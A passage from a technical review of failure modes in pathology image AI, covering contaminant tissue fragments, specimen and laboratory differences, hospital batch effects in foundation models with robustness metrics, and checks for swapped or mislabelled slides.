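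This was close to a worst case, because the researchers used the program's own weights to choose the patches. Random bladder patches did much less harm. At 10% contamination, the program raised false alarms on 16% of benign blocks, compared with 6% on clean slides. A real floater falls between these two cases. Nobody selects it to mislead the program, but its patches come from one spot and probably resemble each other, so they could all have high scores.

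### What the attention weights show

Irmakci and colleagues compared each contaminant's share of the attention with its share of the patches. With 20 foreign patches for every 100 of the patient's, the foreign patches would receive a sixth of the attention if all patches counted equally. In each program, several contaminants received more than their share. In the gestational-age program, the average prostate patch received twice as much attention as the average placenta patch.

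The researchers regard any significant attention to a contaminant as a critical failure, because a program that had learned the biology would not associate decidual arteriopathy with the prostate. That standard is too strict in one respect, since attention pooling gives every patch some weight. High weight also did not always cause errors. The gestational-age program weighted umbilical cord among the most heavily of all tissues, but this did not make its estimates noticeably worse, presumably because the umbilical cord patches had little effect on the score.

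The excess weight can still mislead a pathologist who uses the heatmap to decide where to look. On one prostate biopsy with 10% bladder tissue, three of the four patches with the highest weights were bladder. A pathologist who sees the program highlight tissue from the wrong organ has good reason to doubt its answer, even when it is right.

### How far the results apply

All the slides came from one institution, and each contaminant came from a single slide. The bladder slide showed a low-grade tumour, and there was no normal bladder for comparison. The prostate program may therefore have responded to features that tumours share rather than to bladder tissue itself. A different bladder slide might have done more or less harm.

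The researchers added the contaminants as feature vectors, which skipped tissue detection, a step that might discard some real fragments. But all the slides came from the same scanner, so differences between scanners cannot explain the errors.

The encoders are the most dated part of the study because they were trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, rather than on tissue.

There are also a few reports of errors on real slides. Naito, Tsuneki and colleagues (2021), in *A deep learning model to detect pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma*, tested a program on needle biopsies of the pancreas from a hospital in Kurume, Japan. Its one false alarm on 34 slides without cancer was caused by stomach glands, which the needle had picked up as it passed through the stomach to the pancreas. The glands were the patient's own, but they posed the same problem as a contaminant because they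 did not belong in the specimen. The program reported cancer if the probability for any single patch was above the threshold, so it had no pooling step to dilute them.

Irmakci and colleagues cite this case and two others in which a program reported cancer in lymph nodes because of stray or misplaced tissue; one of the other two was a floater among 80 Camelyon slides. They suggest that such false alarms may be endemic. Three cases are too few to establish that, but they show that the problem is not confined to digitally added patches.

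### Foundation models

Researchers do not appear to have repeated the Northwestern experiments with pathology foundation models. These models are trained on slides of many organs, so they should separate bladder from prostate better than an encoder trained on photographs. That may not be enough, because developers usually train the pooling step on slides of one organ. It then never learns what weight to give a bladder patch, even if the encoder distinguishes it clearly.

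The closest comparison is with blood on the slide. In *Seeing Beyond the Lesion*, Schnorrenberg, Ernsting and colleagues (2026) used brain tissue from beside a lesion, or from biopsies that had missed it, to predict whether the patient had a tumour, inflammation or neither. They trained the same pooling step on features from four foundation models. Their classifier was linear, so a slide's score was an exact sum of patch contributions, as in the worked example above, plus a constant. A neuropathologist examined the five patches that contributed most to the score on each of 183 slides and counted those that were mostly blood from the sampling.

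| Foundation model | Share of the top five patches that were mostly blood |
|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 27.0% |
| H-optimus-0 | 15.7% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 4.4% |
| UNI2-h | 4.0% |

Accuracy was nearly the same with all four models, and blood was no more common among the top patches on misclassified slides than on correctly classified ones. This is only weak evidence that blood is harmless. A formula that used only the number of patches on the slide reached a balanced accuracy of 0.782, against 0.798 for the best foundation model, so the task could be done almost as well without looking at the tissue. Unlike a stray piece of bladder, blood was also routine in these biopsies, so the pooling step had probably been trained on slides containing it. The sevenfold spread does suggest that the choice of encoder affects how much weight irrelevant material gets.

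### Possible defences

The most obvious defence is to add foreign patches to training slides and keep the original label, so that the program learns to give such patches little weight or a neutral score. Pasting real artefacts into training images worked for folds and pen marks. Irmakci and colleagues recommend training against the riskiest tissues, but the nine they tried caused different errors in different programs, so developers would have to cover many tissues. Partial coverage may not help much. The pancreas program's training data included stray epithelium among the 6,207 areas that pathologists had marked as background, but Naito and colleagues attribute the false alarm to too few such examples.

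Another option is to limit how much weight a few patches can receive. *AEM* (2024) adds a penalty to the training objective, equal to a constant times

Σ aᵢ ln aᵢ,

where aᵢ is the weight of patch i. The sum is 0 when one patch has all the weight and reaches its lowest value when all weights are equal, so training favours a more even spread. The purpose of the method is to reduce overfitting, the learning of details peculiar to the training slides, and not to deal with contaminants.

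Capping the relative weight protects against stray tissue only by making the program less sensitive to small lesions. In the worked example, a cap of 5 would lower wc from 80 to 20, and the benign slide would stay benign. But if the ten patches had been the patient's own tumour, the same cap would have made the program miss a cancer. Real tumours can be that small. *BagShift* (2026) describes a lymph node slide on which only 12 of 1,026 patches overlapped a metastasis.

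Software could also score each separate piece of tissue. In the worked example, it would report −0.5 for the biopsy and +4 for the stray fragment, which is much more informative to a pathologist than a single score of +0.25. The scores should stay separate because averaging them could hide a small tumour in one piece. *BagShift* also advises against averaging predictions from different regions, and recommends pooling the patches from all regions instead. Separate scores alone would not identify a contaminant, since needle cores often break and a detached piece with cancer may well be the patient's. They also would not help when the foreign tissue touches the biopsy.

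A program could instead look for foreign tissue before making the diagnosis. General image-quality checks do not cover this. *GrandQC*, for instance, has categories for bubbles, folds, pen marks and foreign objects, but none for another patient's tissue. Paige, a company that sells prostate cancer software, has patented two designs, though a patent is not evidence that a method works. Fuchs, Grady and colleagues (2021), in *Systems and methods for processing electronic images to detect contamination*, describe a model trained on examples of contaminants that decides whether the diagnostic program should process a region. *Systems and methods to process electronic images to categorize intra-slide specimen tissue* describes a method that flags patches that do not match the tissue type in the laboratory's records.

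Irmakci and colleagues doubt that such a filter is practical, because it would have to recognize every tissue in every state of disease without discarding unusual forms of the target disease. A model that good would make the single-organ program unnecessary. This objection is perhaps overstated, since deciding that a patch is not prostate is easier than diagnosing it. But the worry about discarding real disease is well founded, as a case from Trieste shows.

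*STR typing from punched FFPE tissues* (Di Stefano, Bussani and colleagues, 2026) describes a 70-year-old man who had prostate tissue removed for what appeared to be benign enlargement. Among the many fragments, pathologists found two small ones with high-grade urothelial carcinoma, a cancer of the lining of the urinary tract. They suspected contamination because the patient had no known history of such a tumour, but a DNA test showed that the cancer was his own. A filter that discarded bladder-like tissue from prostate slides would have removed the only evidence of it. A safer design would flag the fragments and refer the slide to a person.

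None of the defences that rely on appearance can work if the contaminant is the same kind of tissue as the specimen.

### Finding out where a fragment came from

Once a pathologist suspects a floater, image search can suggest its source. In *A Digital Pathology Solution to Resolve the Tissue Floater Conundrum*, Pantanowitz, Michelow and colleagues made and scanned a slide with two floaters cut from known tumours. They placed the scans of the two original tumours in a collection of 2,325 slides. Their software divided every slide into patches and converted each patch's features into a barcode, a compact code that a computer can compare quickly. When the user marked a floater, the software looked for the slides with the most similar barcodes. It repeatedly returned the correct slide among the top three results within milliseconds.

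The search was more accurate when the user selected more of the floater. However, LabMedica, a trade news site, reports that in a pilot with 300 slides the correct tumour typically ranked first even when the user selected only 5% of the floater.

The test was easy, with only two floaters, both from tumours, and source slides that were certain to be in the collection. A large laboratory might hold hundreds of colon cancers that look alike, and the source may be a block that nobody has scanned. Limiting the search to specimens the laboratory handled at about the same time would probably help. The method also depends on a person noticing the floater first, so it does not protect a program that reads slides unattended.

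Similar images do not prove that two pieces of tissue came from the same person. The quickest further check is a deeper section from the block, which should not contain a floater. This check can miss contaminants in the block itself, and tissue can get into the wrong cassette even in transit. Carll, Fuja and colleagues studied this in *Tissue Contamination during Transportation of Formalin-Fixed, Paraffin-Embedded Blocks* by putting cassettes of crumbly and spongy tissue together in containers of formalin and sending them through a pneumatic tube.

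A deeper section may not settle whether a fragment is foreign. A fragment that is still there may belong to the patient or may have contaminated the block, and one that has gone may have been a floater or a tiny lesion that the microtome cut through. The College of American Pathologists' *Tissue Provenance* describes a tumour block that looked clean on the first section, but genetic sequencing then indicated contamination. The last section cut from the block showed a small piece of unexpected tissue, and a DNA test confirmed that it was foreign. A program that received only a scan of the first section could not have detected it.

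DNA testing can show whether the fragment and the rest of the specimen came from the same person. At the University of Nebraska laboratory described in the College's article, staff scrape the suspect cells off the slide with a scalpel under magnification and compare their short tandem repeats with those in a reference sample from the patient, which may be a cheek swab, blood, an earlier specimen or undisputed tissue on the same slide. As few as 100 cells have been enough, and staining does not prevent testing. In the Trieste case, all 16 markers matched, and the result was about 2.5 × 10²¹ times more likely if both samples came from one man than if they came from two unrelated people.

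DNA testing can fail on bone and other hard specimens that have been softened with acid, which destroys DNA. It can also fail because of formalin damage or too little tissue, as in the case that Burke, McCaffrey and Mackle (2009) report in *Contamination of histology biopsy specimen*. In that case, the doctors avoided unnecessary major surgery because they noticed that the biopsy result did not fit the patient's history or the endoscopy.

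Tumours can also complicate the comparison because their DNA mutates. In another of the Nebraska laboratory's cases, pathologists found tumour in tissue from an apparently normal endoscopy and suspected a floater. The tumour's DNA profile shared its main peaks with the patient's but had many extra ones. Further staining showed that the tumour had lost two DNA repair proteins, which explained the extra peaks, and the tumour was the patient's own.

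If DNA testing shows that the tissue is not the patient's, the laboratory still has to find out whose it is, because the other patient's specimen may be missing an important piece. DNA testing can confirm a suspected source but cannot search an archive of images, so a list of similar slides helps the laboratory decide which blocks to test first.

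## Specimens and laboratories the model was not trained on

A program may misread even a sharp, evenly stained, correctly labelled slide with no foreign tissue. This can happen when the specimen is of a kind missing from the training slides, such as a whole prostate instead of a needle core, or when the slide comes from a laboratory with different stains and a different scanner. Pathologists adjust to both differences with little effort.

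### Biopsies and surgical specimens

Needle biopsies and surgically removed prostates are tissue from the same organ and go through the same stains and scanners, so a cancer detector trained on one might work on the other. *Stress testing deep learning models for prostate cancer detection* (Flannery, Sandler and colleagues, 2024) tested this with slides from 50 biopsies and 100 prostate removals at the University of Pennsylvania. The researchers trained one network on biopsies, another on surgical slides and a third on both, and kept back a fifth of the slides for testing. To keep colour from affecting the comparison, they used slides from a single scanner model, normalized the stains and varied the colours at random during training.

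| Training slides | Test slides | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsies | Biopsies | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| Biopsies | Surgical | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Surgical | Surgical | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Surgical | Biopsies | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Both | Biopsies | 0.96 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| Both | Surgical | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

In tests on low-magnification patches, the biopsy network missed half of the cancerous patches from surgical slides. The surgical network found nearly all the cancerous patches from biopsies but also flagged 77% of the benign ones as cancerous.

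Pathologists who reviewed the errors found that the biopsy network often mistook large cancerous glands for benign ones. The surgical network tended to mark any biopsy gland with a visible opening as cancer. A needle core is about 1 millimetre wide, so it rarely contains a whole large gland, and the needle may also cut or squash glands. Flannery and colleagues consider these differences in shape the likely cause but have not proved it, because nobody had outlined the individual glands for measurement.

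The F1 scores in the table are inconsistent with the other columns. Both networks were tested on the same biopsy patches, but the biopsy network's F1 of 0.93 implies that about 85% of them contained cancer, while the surgical network's 0.53 implies about a third. Some of the figures must therefore be wrong or calculated in different ways, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

The direction of the effect is better supported. Flannery and colleagues also ran both networks on biopsies from a clinical trial, and two pathologists compared the results without knowing which network had produced each. The pathologists preferred the biopsy network on 77% of slides, and on 92% of those with enough cancer for further analysis. Three other network designs showed the same pattern.

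Both networks were small and learned from few slides, and the biopsy network averaged an F1 of only 0.48 per slide even on biopsies. A system trained on thousands of patients might transfer better. A network trained on both kinds of specimen matched the surgical network on surgical slides, but specificity on biopsies fell from 0.68 to 0.41, perhaps because there were twice as many surgical slides as biopsy slides and each surgical slide holds far more tissue. Mixing specimen types in training may therefore not be enough, and a laboratory should test a biopsy detector on its own surgical slides before using it on them.

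### Small samples and low tumour content

The minimum amount of tissue a program needs depends on the task. Cancer can be visible in a single patch, but some programs predict a property of the whole tumour. Hu, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Deep Learning Histogenomic Models*, measured the minimum for a program that predicts the DNA repair defect microsatellite instability from slides of prostate cancer. Tumours with the defect may respond to immunotherapy. The program used attention pooling and was trained on 4,015 slides, of which 1.8% came from tumours with the defect.

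To imitate small specimens, the researchers ran the program on random selections of patches from 1,523 other slides. AUROC held up with as few as 50 patches, or 0.6 square millimetres of tissue. A core 1 millimetre wide and 0.6 millimetres long provides that much, and almost every slide in the collection had more.

Tumour content was a tighter limit. On 60 slides, pathologists outlined the tumour, and the researchers drew sets of 200 patches with varying shares of tumour and stroma. AUROC began to fall when tumour made up less than half of the patches, and a quarter of the slides in the collection were below that level.

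The simulation probably makes small specimens look easier to diagnose than they are. Fifty patches chosen at random from a large slide still represent different parts of the tumour, while a real fragment of 0.6 square millimetres comes from one spot and may be crushed or consist mostly of edge. AUROC also would not reveal a uniform shift in the scores as tissue shrinks.

Neither study reports separate results for tissue altered by treatment or for frozen sections, which are both plausible sources of error. Hormone treatment shrinks prostate cancer glands and makes their nucleoli harder to see, so treated cancer can look harmless. Technicians prepare frozen sections when a surgeon needs a quick answer during an operation. They freeze the tissue instead of embedding it in paraffin, and ice crystals leave holes in it and distort the nuclei. A program trained on untreated, paraffin-embedded tissue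 needs separate tests on treated tissue and on frozen sections.

### Laboratory signatures

Batch effects give each laboratory's slides a recognizable appearance. In *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection*, Aubreville (2021) trained programs to find dividing cells in breast cancer images from four scanners. Programs trained on one scanner had an average F1 of 0.683 on images from that scanner and 0.325 on images from another. A standard statistical measure of how much the images differed did not predict the drop in F1.

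Foundation models have reduced the problem but not removed it. Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, found that the models' feature vectors still contained distinct hospital signatures, which could bias predictions. In June 2026 BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, reported on a larger study of 20 foundation models, for which its researchers and their partners developed the PathoROB benchmark. In that study, a simple classifier could identify a patch's hospital from the feature vector alone with 88% to 98% accuracy.

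*Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (2026) notes that hospital signatures can lower accuracy at new sites even after stain normalization to remove colour differences, and that many studies still test foundation models on data from only one institution.

### When hospital and disease go together

A hospital signature is harmless if the classifier ignores it, but the classifier may learn to use it to predict a disease if one hospital contributes more cases of that disease to the training data than another.

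Suppose a developer collects 1,000 slides from each of two hospitals. Hospital A is a cancer centre, and 900 of its slides show cancer. Hospital B does mostly routine checks, and 100 of its slides show cancer. The tissue itself contains one clue, a suspicious pattern that appears in 80% of cancer slides and 20% of benign slides.

A program that relies on the suspicious tissue pattern classifies 80% of the slides correctly. A program that ignores the tissue and calls every slide with hospital A's stain cancer and every slide with hospital B's stain benign classifies 90% correctly, so training favours the stain rule. Even a program that uses both clues ends up following the stain. Among hospital B's slides with the suspicious pattern, 180 are benign and only 80 are cancers, so "benign" remains the better guess.

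Testing on other slides from the same two hospitals would confirm the 90% accuracy. If B then opens a cancer clinic and half of its slides show cancer, the program will miss every cancer there, and its accuracy at B will be 50%. A program that relied on the tissue would still be right 80% of the time. At a third hospital, the first program's answers would depend on which hospital's stain the slides resembled.

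BIFOLD describes a real case in which a model confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital that the model associated with healthy tissue. Public data such as The Cancer Genome Atlas, which many developers use for training, can also encourage this kind of error. Each code for a sample's source in the atlas stands for one institution and one type of cancer, so a model that can identify the code from an image can also infer the diagnosis.

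Developers can reduce the risk by balancing diagnoses within each hospital and by testing on hospitals that contributed no training slides. Chai and colleagues found that foundation models were more robust to new stains and scanners in sarcoma when the training set included a few slides with varied staining.

### The PathoROB robustness index

The index depends on whether patches with similar feature vectors share a tissue type or a hospital. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, set out the calculation:

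1. Convert every patch in the dataset into a feature vector.
2. Pick one patch and find the k patches with the most similar vectors, leaving out any from the same slide.
3. Among these neighbours, count those with the same tissue type from a different hospital. Call this number SO, for "same biology, other hospital".
4. Count the neighbours with a different tissue type from the same hospital. Call this number OS.
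5. Repeat for every patch, add up the counts, and calculate

RI = ΣSO / (ΣSO + ΣOS).

The index counts only neighbours that share either the patch's tissue type or its hospital, but not both. It leaves out those that share both because either could explain the similarity. Suppose a tumour patch from hospital A has 11 neighbours: seven tumour patches from A, three tumour patches from B and one normal patch from A. The seven do not count, the three from B make SO 3, and the normal patch makes OS 1. If every patch had the same counts, the index would be 0.75. A value of 1 means that all counted neighbours share the patch's tissue type, 0 means that they all share its hospital, and 0.5 means an even split.

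*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) used an earlier version of the index with a break-even point of 1, which only Virchow2 exceeded. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

The choice of k affects the result. For each model, the researchers find the k at which a patch's neighbours best predict its tissue type, then use the median for all models. The median is 11 for Camelyon, the lymph node dataset.

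The table below shows the average index over three datasets, as given in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, and the index on Camelyon alone.

| Foundation model | Average index | Index on Camelyon |
|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.62 | 0.38 |
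| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.02 |

Results differed greatly between datasets, which the averages do not show. On Camelyon, 98% of the informative neighbours of Phikon-v2's patches showed the wrong tissue and came from the same hospital, but the model scored 0.77 on images of the oesophagus.

### The robustness margin

Grisi and colleagues found a serious flaw in the index, which counts a patch only if at least one of its 11 nearest neighbours is informative. On Camelyon, only 10% to 46% of patches met this condition, depending on the model, and the first informative neighbour typically appeared at about rank 149. The index therefore ignores most patches and scores different models on different patches.

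The alternative that Grisi and colleagues propose is a margin for every patch. They find the five nearest patches with the same tissue from other hospitals and call their average distance d_SO. They do the same for the five nearest patches of different tissue from the patch's own hospital, which gives d_OS. The margin is

(d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO).

If a patch's distance is 0.30 to different tissue from the same hospital and 0.20 to matching tissue, its margin is 0.20. Virchow2 and CONCH had the highest median margin of the 20 models on Camelyon, at 0.20. A negative margin means that a patch is closer to different tissue from the same hospital than to matching tissue. Seven models had a negative median, with Hibou-L lowest at −0.44.

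Even the better models had some Camelyon patches with a margin of zero or below. The share was 9% for GenBio-PathFM, 13% for Virchow2, 37% for UNI2-h and 99% for Hibou-L. CONCH had the same median margin as Virchow2, but 23% of its patches were at or below zero. The models ranked similarly on all three datasets, with correlations of about 0.9.

To test whether the margin predicts errors, Grisi and colleagues trained simple classifiers on sets of patches with a progressively stronger link between hospital and tissue type. They scored the link from 0, where the two are unrelated, to 1, where the hospital determines the label. The two hospitals in the example above would score 0.8. Models with higher margins lost less accuracy as the link grew stronger, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93. The correlations were lower on hospitals absent from training, at 0.64 to 0.85.

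How accurately a classifier could identify the hospital is a simpler measure that ranks models about as well. It predicted the order of the median margins almost perfectly (a correlation of −0.94) and the order of the index scores equally well. The main benefit of the margin is that it identifies vulnerable patches. A laboratory could use it to check whether these patches are concentrated in one type of cancer, although Grisi and colleagues have not yet demonstrated this use.

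The study also tested four models that summarize a whole slide in one vector, using 1,000 prostate biopsies from two hospitals. Only PRISM had a positive median margin. When the labels were prostate cancer grade groups instead of cancer or benign, all four median margins were negative. The differences between grade groups are subtler, so the hospital's signature may more easily outweigh them, but that test also used a different set of biopsies.

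### Signatures of single slides

Slides from one hospital can also differ in recognizable ways. The nine slides in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* came from nine patients at one Dutch hospital, yet the foundation models' features identified a patch's source slide 81% to 90% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Identification remained accurate after the researchers converted the images to greyscale, so the differences are not only in colour.

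The researchers then used models to classify patches as benign tissue or as one of the Gleason patterns, which describe how far cancerous glands have lost their normal structure. Accuracy was 72% to 80% when the training and test patches came from the same slide, but 47% to 60% when the test slide was new. Judging by the published patch counts, always guessing the most common pattern would have been right for about 46% of patches on the average slide, so some models did hardly better than this.

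Part of this gap probably comes from differences in disease between patients rather than from the laboratory. Samples of one man's cancer resemble each other more than they resemble another man's, so a model that describes tissue accurately would also be able to tell patients apart. A classifier trained on only eight slides also has few examples of each pattern to learn from.

The results show the risk of choosing a model by its robustness score alone. HistoEncoder, which was trained only on prostate tissue, had the strongest slide signature but also the best accuracy on new slides. Virchow2, which had the highest score on the earlier robustness index, was among the least accurate on new slides. HistoEncoder had an advantage because it received larger patches than the other models.

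### Fine-tuning against stain and scanner differences

Developers can retrain an existing foundation model so that the same tissue gets similar feature vectors whatever the stain or scanner. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes one such method, SPECTRA. Its training images come from PLISM, a public dataset with neighbouring sections of 46 tissue types, prepared with 13 staining procedures and scanned on seven scanners. Software aligned the resulting 91 images, so each of 16,278 locations shows nearly the same tissue in all of them.

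Each training step uses the same 900 locations in two of the images. Training pulls each patch's vector towards that of the patch at the same location in the other image and pushes it away from the other 899. All 900 candidates share a stain and scanner, so the model has to use the tissue to find the match. SPECTRA trains only small added modules, with fewer than 5% as many parameters as the model, and the best versions appeared after 100 to 200 steps.

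In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, the company Waiv had already fine-tuned ten foundation models and raised their average index from 0.72 to 0.87. The preprint does not explain the training method, so outsiders cannot repeat it. Both groups got almost the same results on the five models they had in common.

| Foundation model | Original index | After Waiv's method | After SPECTRA |
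|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

The gains from SPECTRA are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the index itself to decide which version of each model to keep. In Waiv's results, an automatic grouping of Phikon-v2's vectors for lymph node patches matched the hospital before fine-tuning and had no relationship to whether a patch contained tumour. After fine-tuning, the grouping matched the presence of tumour and had almost no relationship to the hospital, even though fine-tuning had not used slides from any of the five hospitals.

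Accuracy on other tasks improved much less. SPECTRA raised every model's average AUROC on 38 slide-level tasks, such as predicting gene mutations, by 0.009 to 0.038, but no average exceeded 0.70. Waiv's method raised the average score on 63 slide-level tasks from 54.9 to 56.6 out of 100.

On Waiv's prostate biopsy grading task, agreement with the reference grades rose for five models and fell for five, and the average stayed at 96.2 out of 100. The scores were already close to the maximum. The training and test slides also came from the same two-hospital collection, so a model could use hospital signatures without scoring lower. For these reasons, the result does not show that robustness is useless for grading.

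Fine-tuning also had drawbacks. With SPECTRA, the predicted probabilities became less reliable for four of the seven models. On a set of patches from The Cancer Genome Atlas, accuracy fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 percentage points. The models may have become less able to use signs of the hospital to predict cancer type, since the two are linked in that archive, or they may have lost useful information about the tissue. The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations.

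The SPECTRA study acknowledges that it did not measure diagnostic accuracy. *HERO* (September 2026) notes that evaluations still lacked a test of slide-level robustness on real clinical tasks across institutions. Such a test would involve training one diagnostic program with the original model and another with the fine-tuned model at one group of hospitals, then comparing them at other hospitals without changing the threshold.

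## Swapped and mislabelled specimens

If two men's prostate cores are swapped at the bench, both slides still show well-prepared prostate tissue with the usual stain and no foreign fragments. Unlike folds, contaminants and unfamiliar scanners, a swap between similar specimens does not change the image. The error is that the image is linked to the wrong name.

### Why a better classifier does not help

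Suppose man A has cancer and man B does not, and someone puts each man's cores in the other's cassette. A perfect program reads the slide filed under B's name and reports cancer, which is correct for the tissue but wrong for B. B may have a healthy prostate removed while A goes untreated. Better training or a better encoder would not prevent this error, because the program's output depends only on the pixels. The program may also be highly confident, since the tissue is typical of what it was trained on.

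Swapping two men's biopsies changes who is diagnosed with cancer only if exactly one of them has it. If a share p of biopsies contain cancer and swaps happen at random, the probability of this is 2p(1 − p), or 48% when p = 0.4. In the other 52% of swaps, both reports are still right about whether cancer is present, though the grade may be wrong, and staff have little reason to suspect a swap.

A person or program can detect a swap only by comparing the slide with information that did not move with the tissue. Several such checks exist, and each misses some kinds of swap.

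| Check | Input | Compared with | Output | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcode | Code on the slide | Code on the block and the case record | Match or mismatch | Wrong tissue under the right code |
| Block photograph | Image of the slide | Photograph of the block's cut face | Missing or extra pieces, judged by eye | Mistakes made before cutting; cores that look alike |
| Fragment count | Number of pieces on the slide | Number recorded at the bench | Difference in count | Specimens with equal counts |
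| Organ | Small overview image of the slide | Organ in the record | Predicted organ and its probability | Swaps within one organ |
| Stain and fixation | Overview image or patches | Stain and preparation in the record | Predicted stain or preparation | Swaps between two routine slides |
| Tissue matching | Features of the slide | Other slides from the same patient | Similarity score | Swaps of whole cases; new tumours |
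| DNA | Cells from the slide or block | Reference sample from the patient | Match, mismatch or mixture | Reference from the wrong person; damaged DNA |

### Barcodes and block photographs

A barcode check compares the code on a slide with the code on a block. If someone scans both at the microtome, the software can flag a section that a technician has labelled with another block's code.

Scanning specimen codes confirms that the labels match but doesn't examine the tissue. Most of the errors reported in *Specimen labeling errors in surgical pathology* arose in the gross room. If someone there puts patient A's tissue in a cassette coded for patient B, all later scans will match each other and the records will show no error.

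Photographing the block lets the pathologist compare the tissue itself with the scanned slide. A pathology laboratory in Caltagirone, Sicily, installed a camera called BlocDoc beside each microtome. After cutting a section, the technician places the block in the device, which reads the barcode and photographs the cut face in ordinary and polarized light. This takes about four seconds, and the photograph goes into the case record.

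The laboratory photographed 11,248 blocks. In 98 of them (0.9%), mostly tiny specimens, some of the tissue had not reached the slide. Technicians had noticed almost none of these omissions by eye. One omission mattered because the slide contained no tissue and a fresh section showed adenocarcinoma, a gland-forming cancer. Specimens made up of many large pieces, such as prostate chippings, nearly always differed from their slides to some extent. Staff recut 20 of these blocks and found nothing important.

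These results are about missing tissue, not swaps, and one of the pathologists involved is an inventor on a related patent. The same comparison should expose a slide whose outline does not match its block. It is less useful for needle cores, which are all thin strips of similar length. It also cannot detect a mistake made before the block was cut, because a block that contains the wrong man's tissue will still match its own slide. The laboratory suggests also taking photographs at the bench, so that the comparison could begin one step earlier.

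*CountPath* (2025) describes software that counts the tissue fragments on a slide so that staff can check the number against what the laboratory received. It reports that 20 to 30 cases a day need review and that up to five of these need a correction such as recutting, so at least three quarters of the reviews lead to no correction. Cores often break, and reviewers disagree about whether a break matters. The check would also miss a swap between two prostate cases with three cores per cassette.

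### Predicted organ, stain and fixation

Software can also predict a detail the laboratory has already recorded about a slide, such as the organ it came from, and raise an alarm if the prediction and the record disagree. Aswolinskiy, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Organ-of-Origin Classification for Digital Pathology Quality Control*, trained a program to name the organ from one thumbnail, a small overview image of the whole slide. They used 16,624 slides from two public archives, sorted into 13 organs and "other". Each prediction takes about 0.2 seconds.

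Balanced accuracy was 90% on 2,857 slides from elsewhere that covered five organs, and 62% on 12,348 slides that covered all 14 classes. The 62% figure is more realistic for a general laboratory, which receives tissue from the whole body. Most of the training slides came from operations to remove tumours, so accuracy on small biopsies could be lower. Some of the confident errors may have been correct predictions, since a manual review suggested that a few slides were wrongly labelled in the archives. All but one of the researchers work for PAICON, a company in this field.

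Checking whether a slide matches its recorded organ is easier than identifying the organ from the slide alone. A program may give stomach and colon similar probabilities but still give prostate a very low one. A laboratory could therefore raise an alarm only when the recorded organ gets a very low probability, and ignore cases where another organ is just more probable.

The same method works for stains. In *Efficient Special Stain Classification*, Thaeter, Grashei and colleagues (2026) collected 4,172 slides at the Technical University of Munich. The 16 classes were 14 special stains, which highlight particular structures or microbes, plus haematoxylin and eosin on paraffin and on frozen sections. A program that pooled all the patches of a slide had an average F1 of 0.941, and one that used only a thumbnail had 0.897. The thumbnail program was about 300 times faster, and at the published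 speeds it would check 100,000 slides in about five hours instead of about two months.

Most of the confusion was between stains that look alike. Von Kossa, a stain for calcium, was sometimes mistaken for Prussian blue, a stain for iron, because laboratories may use the same pink background dye with both. While collecting the slides, the researchers found one stained with haematoxylin and eosin that the archive listed as Ziehl–Neelsen, a stain for tuberculosis bacteria. They had already found several other wrong or outdated labels there, often only after reviewing a whole collection by hand. A program of this sort has to treat a blank entry as haematoxylin and eosin, because the College of American Pathologists' *Uniform labeling summary recommendations* do not require a stain name on routine slides.

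*Deep Learning-Based Fixation Type Prediction for Quality Assurance in Digital Pathology* (Thaeter, Niedermair and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that predicts whether tissue was frozen or fixed in formalin. It uses the thumbnail that a scanner takes before the full scan, so staff could correct the record before that scan begins.

| Slides from | Scanner maker | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
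| Munich, where the program was trained | Leica | 89% | 0.94 |
| The Cancer Genome Atlas | Leica | 81% | 0.88 |
| Augsburg | Philips | 56% | 0.72 |
| Regensburg | 3DHISTECH | 50% | 0.72 |

Half of the Regensburg slides were frozen and half were not, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The program's F1 there was 0.66, almost exactly the value for a program that puts every slide in the same class. Its scores still partly separated the two classes (AUROC 0.72), so the new scanner had probably shifted them all past the threshold. A new threshold might recover part of the accuracy. Without one, the check would flag nearly every slide of one kind and none of the other.

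Stain and fixation checks are mainly useful for correcting archive records. They can reveal a swap only if the two slides were prepared differently, but the great majority of laboratory slides are paraffin sections with the same routine stain.

### Matching tissue to a patient

Only a check that recognizes individuals could detect a swap between two men's prostate cores, and it is not obvious that tissue under a microscope differs from person to person the way fingerprints and faces do.

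Ganz, Ammeling and colleagues (2024), in *Re-identification from histopathology images*, studied whether networks could recognise patients from their slides, which would threaten privacy because someone might link an anonymous slide in a public archive to a named patient. They trained networks with one output for each patient and tested them on other slides from the same patients. Two groups, of 209 and 226 patients, had different types of lung cancer, and a third group of 244 had meningioma, a tumour of the membranes around the brain. The best F1 for each group was between 50% and 62%, although guessing would name the right patient less than 1% of the time. In the journal version, Ganz and colleagues (2025) also tried newer encoders and classifiers, and the best F1 rose to between 77% and 80%.

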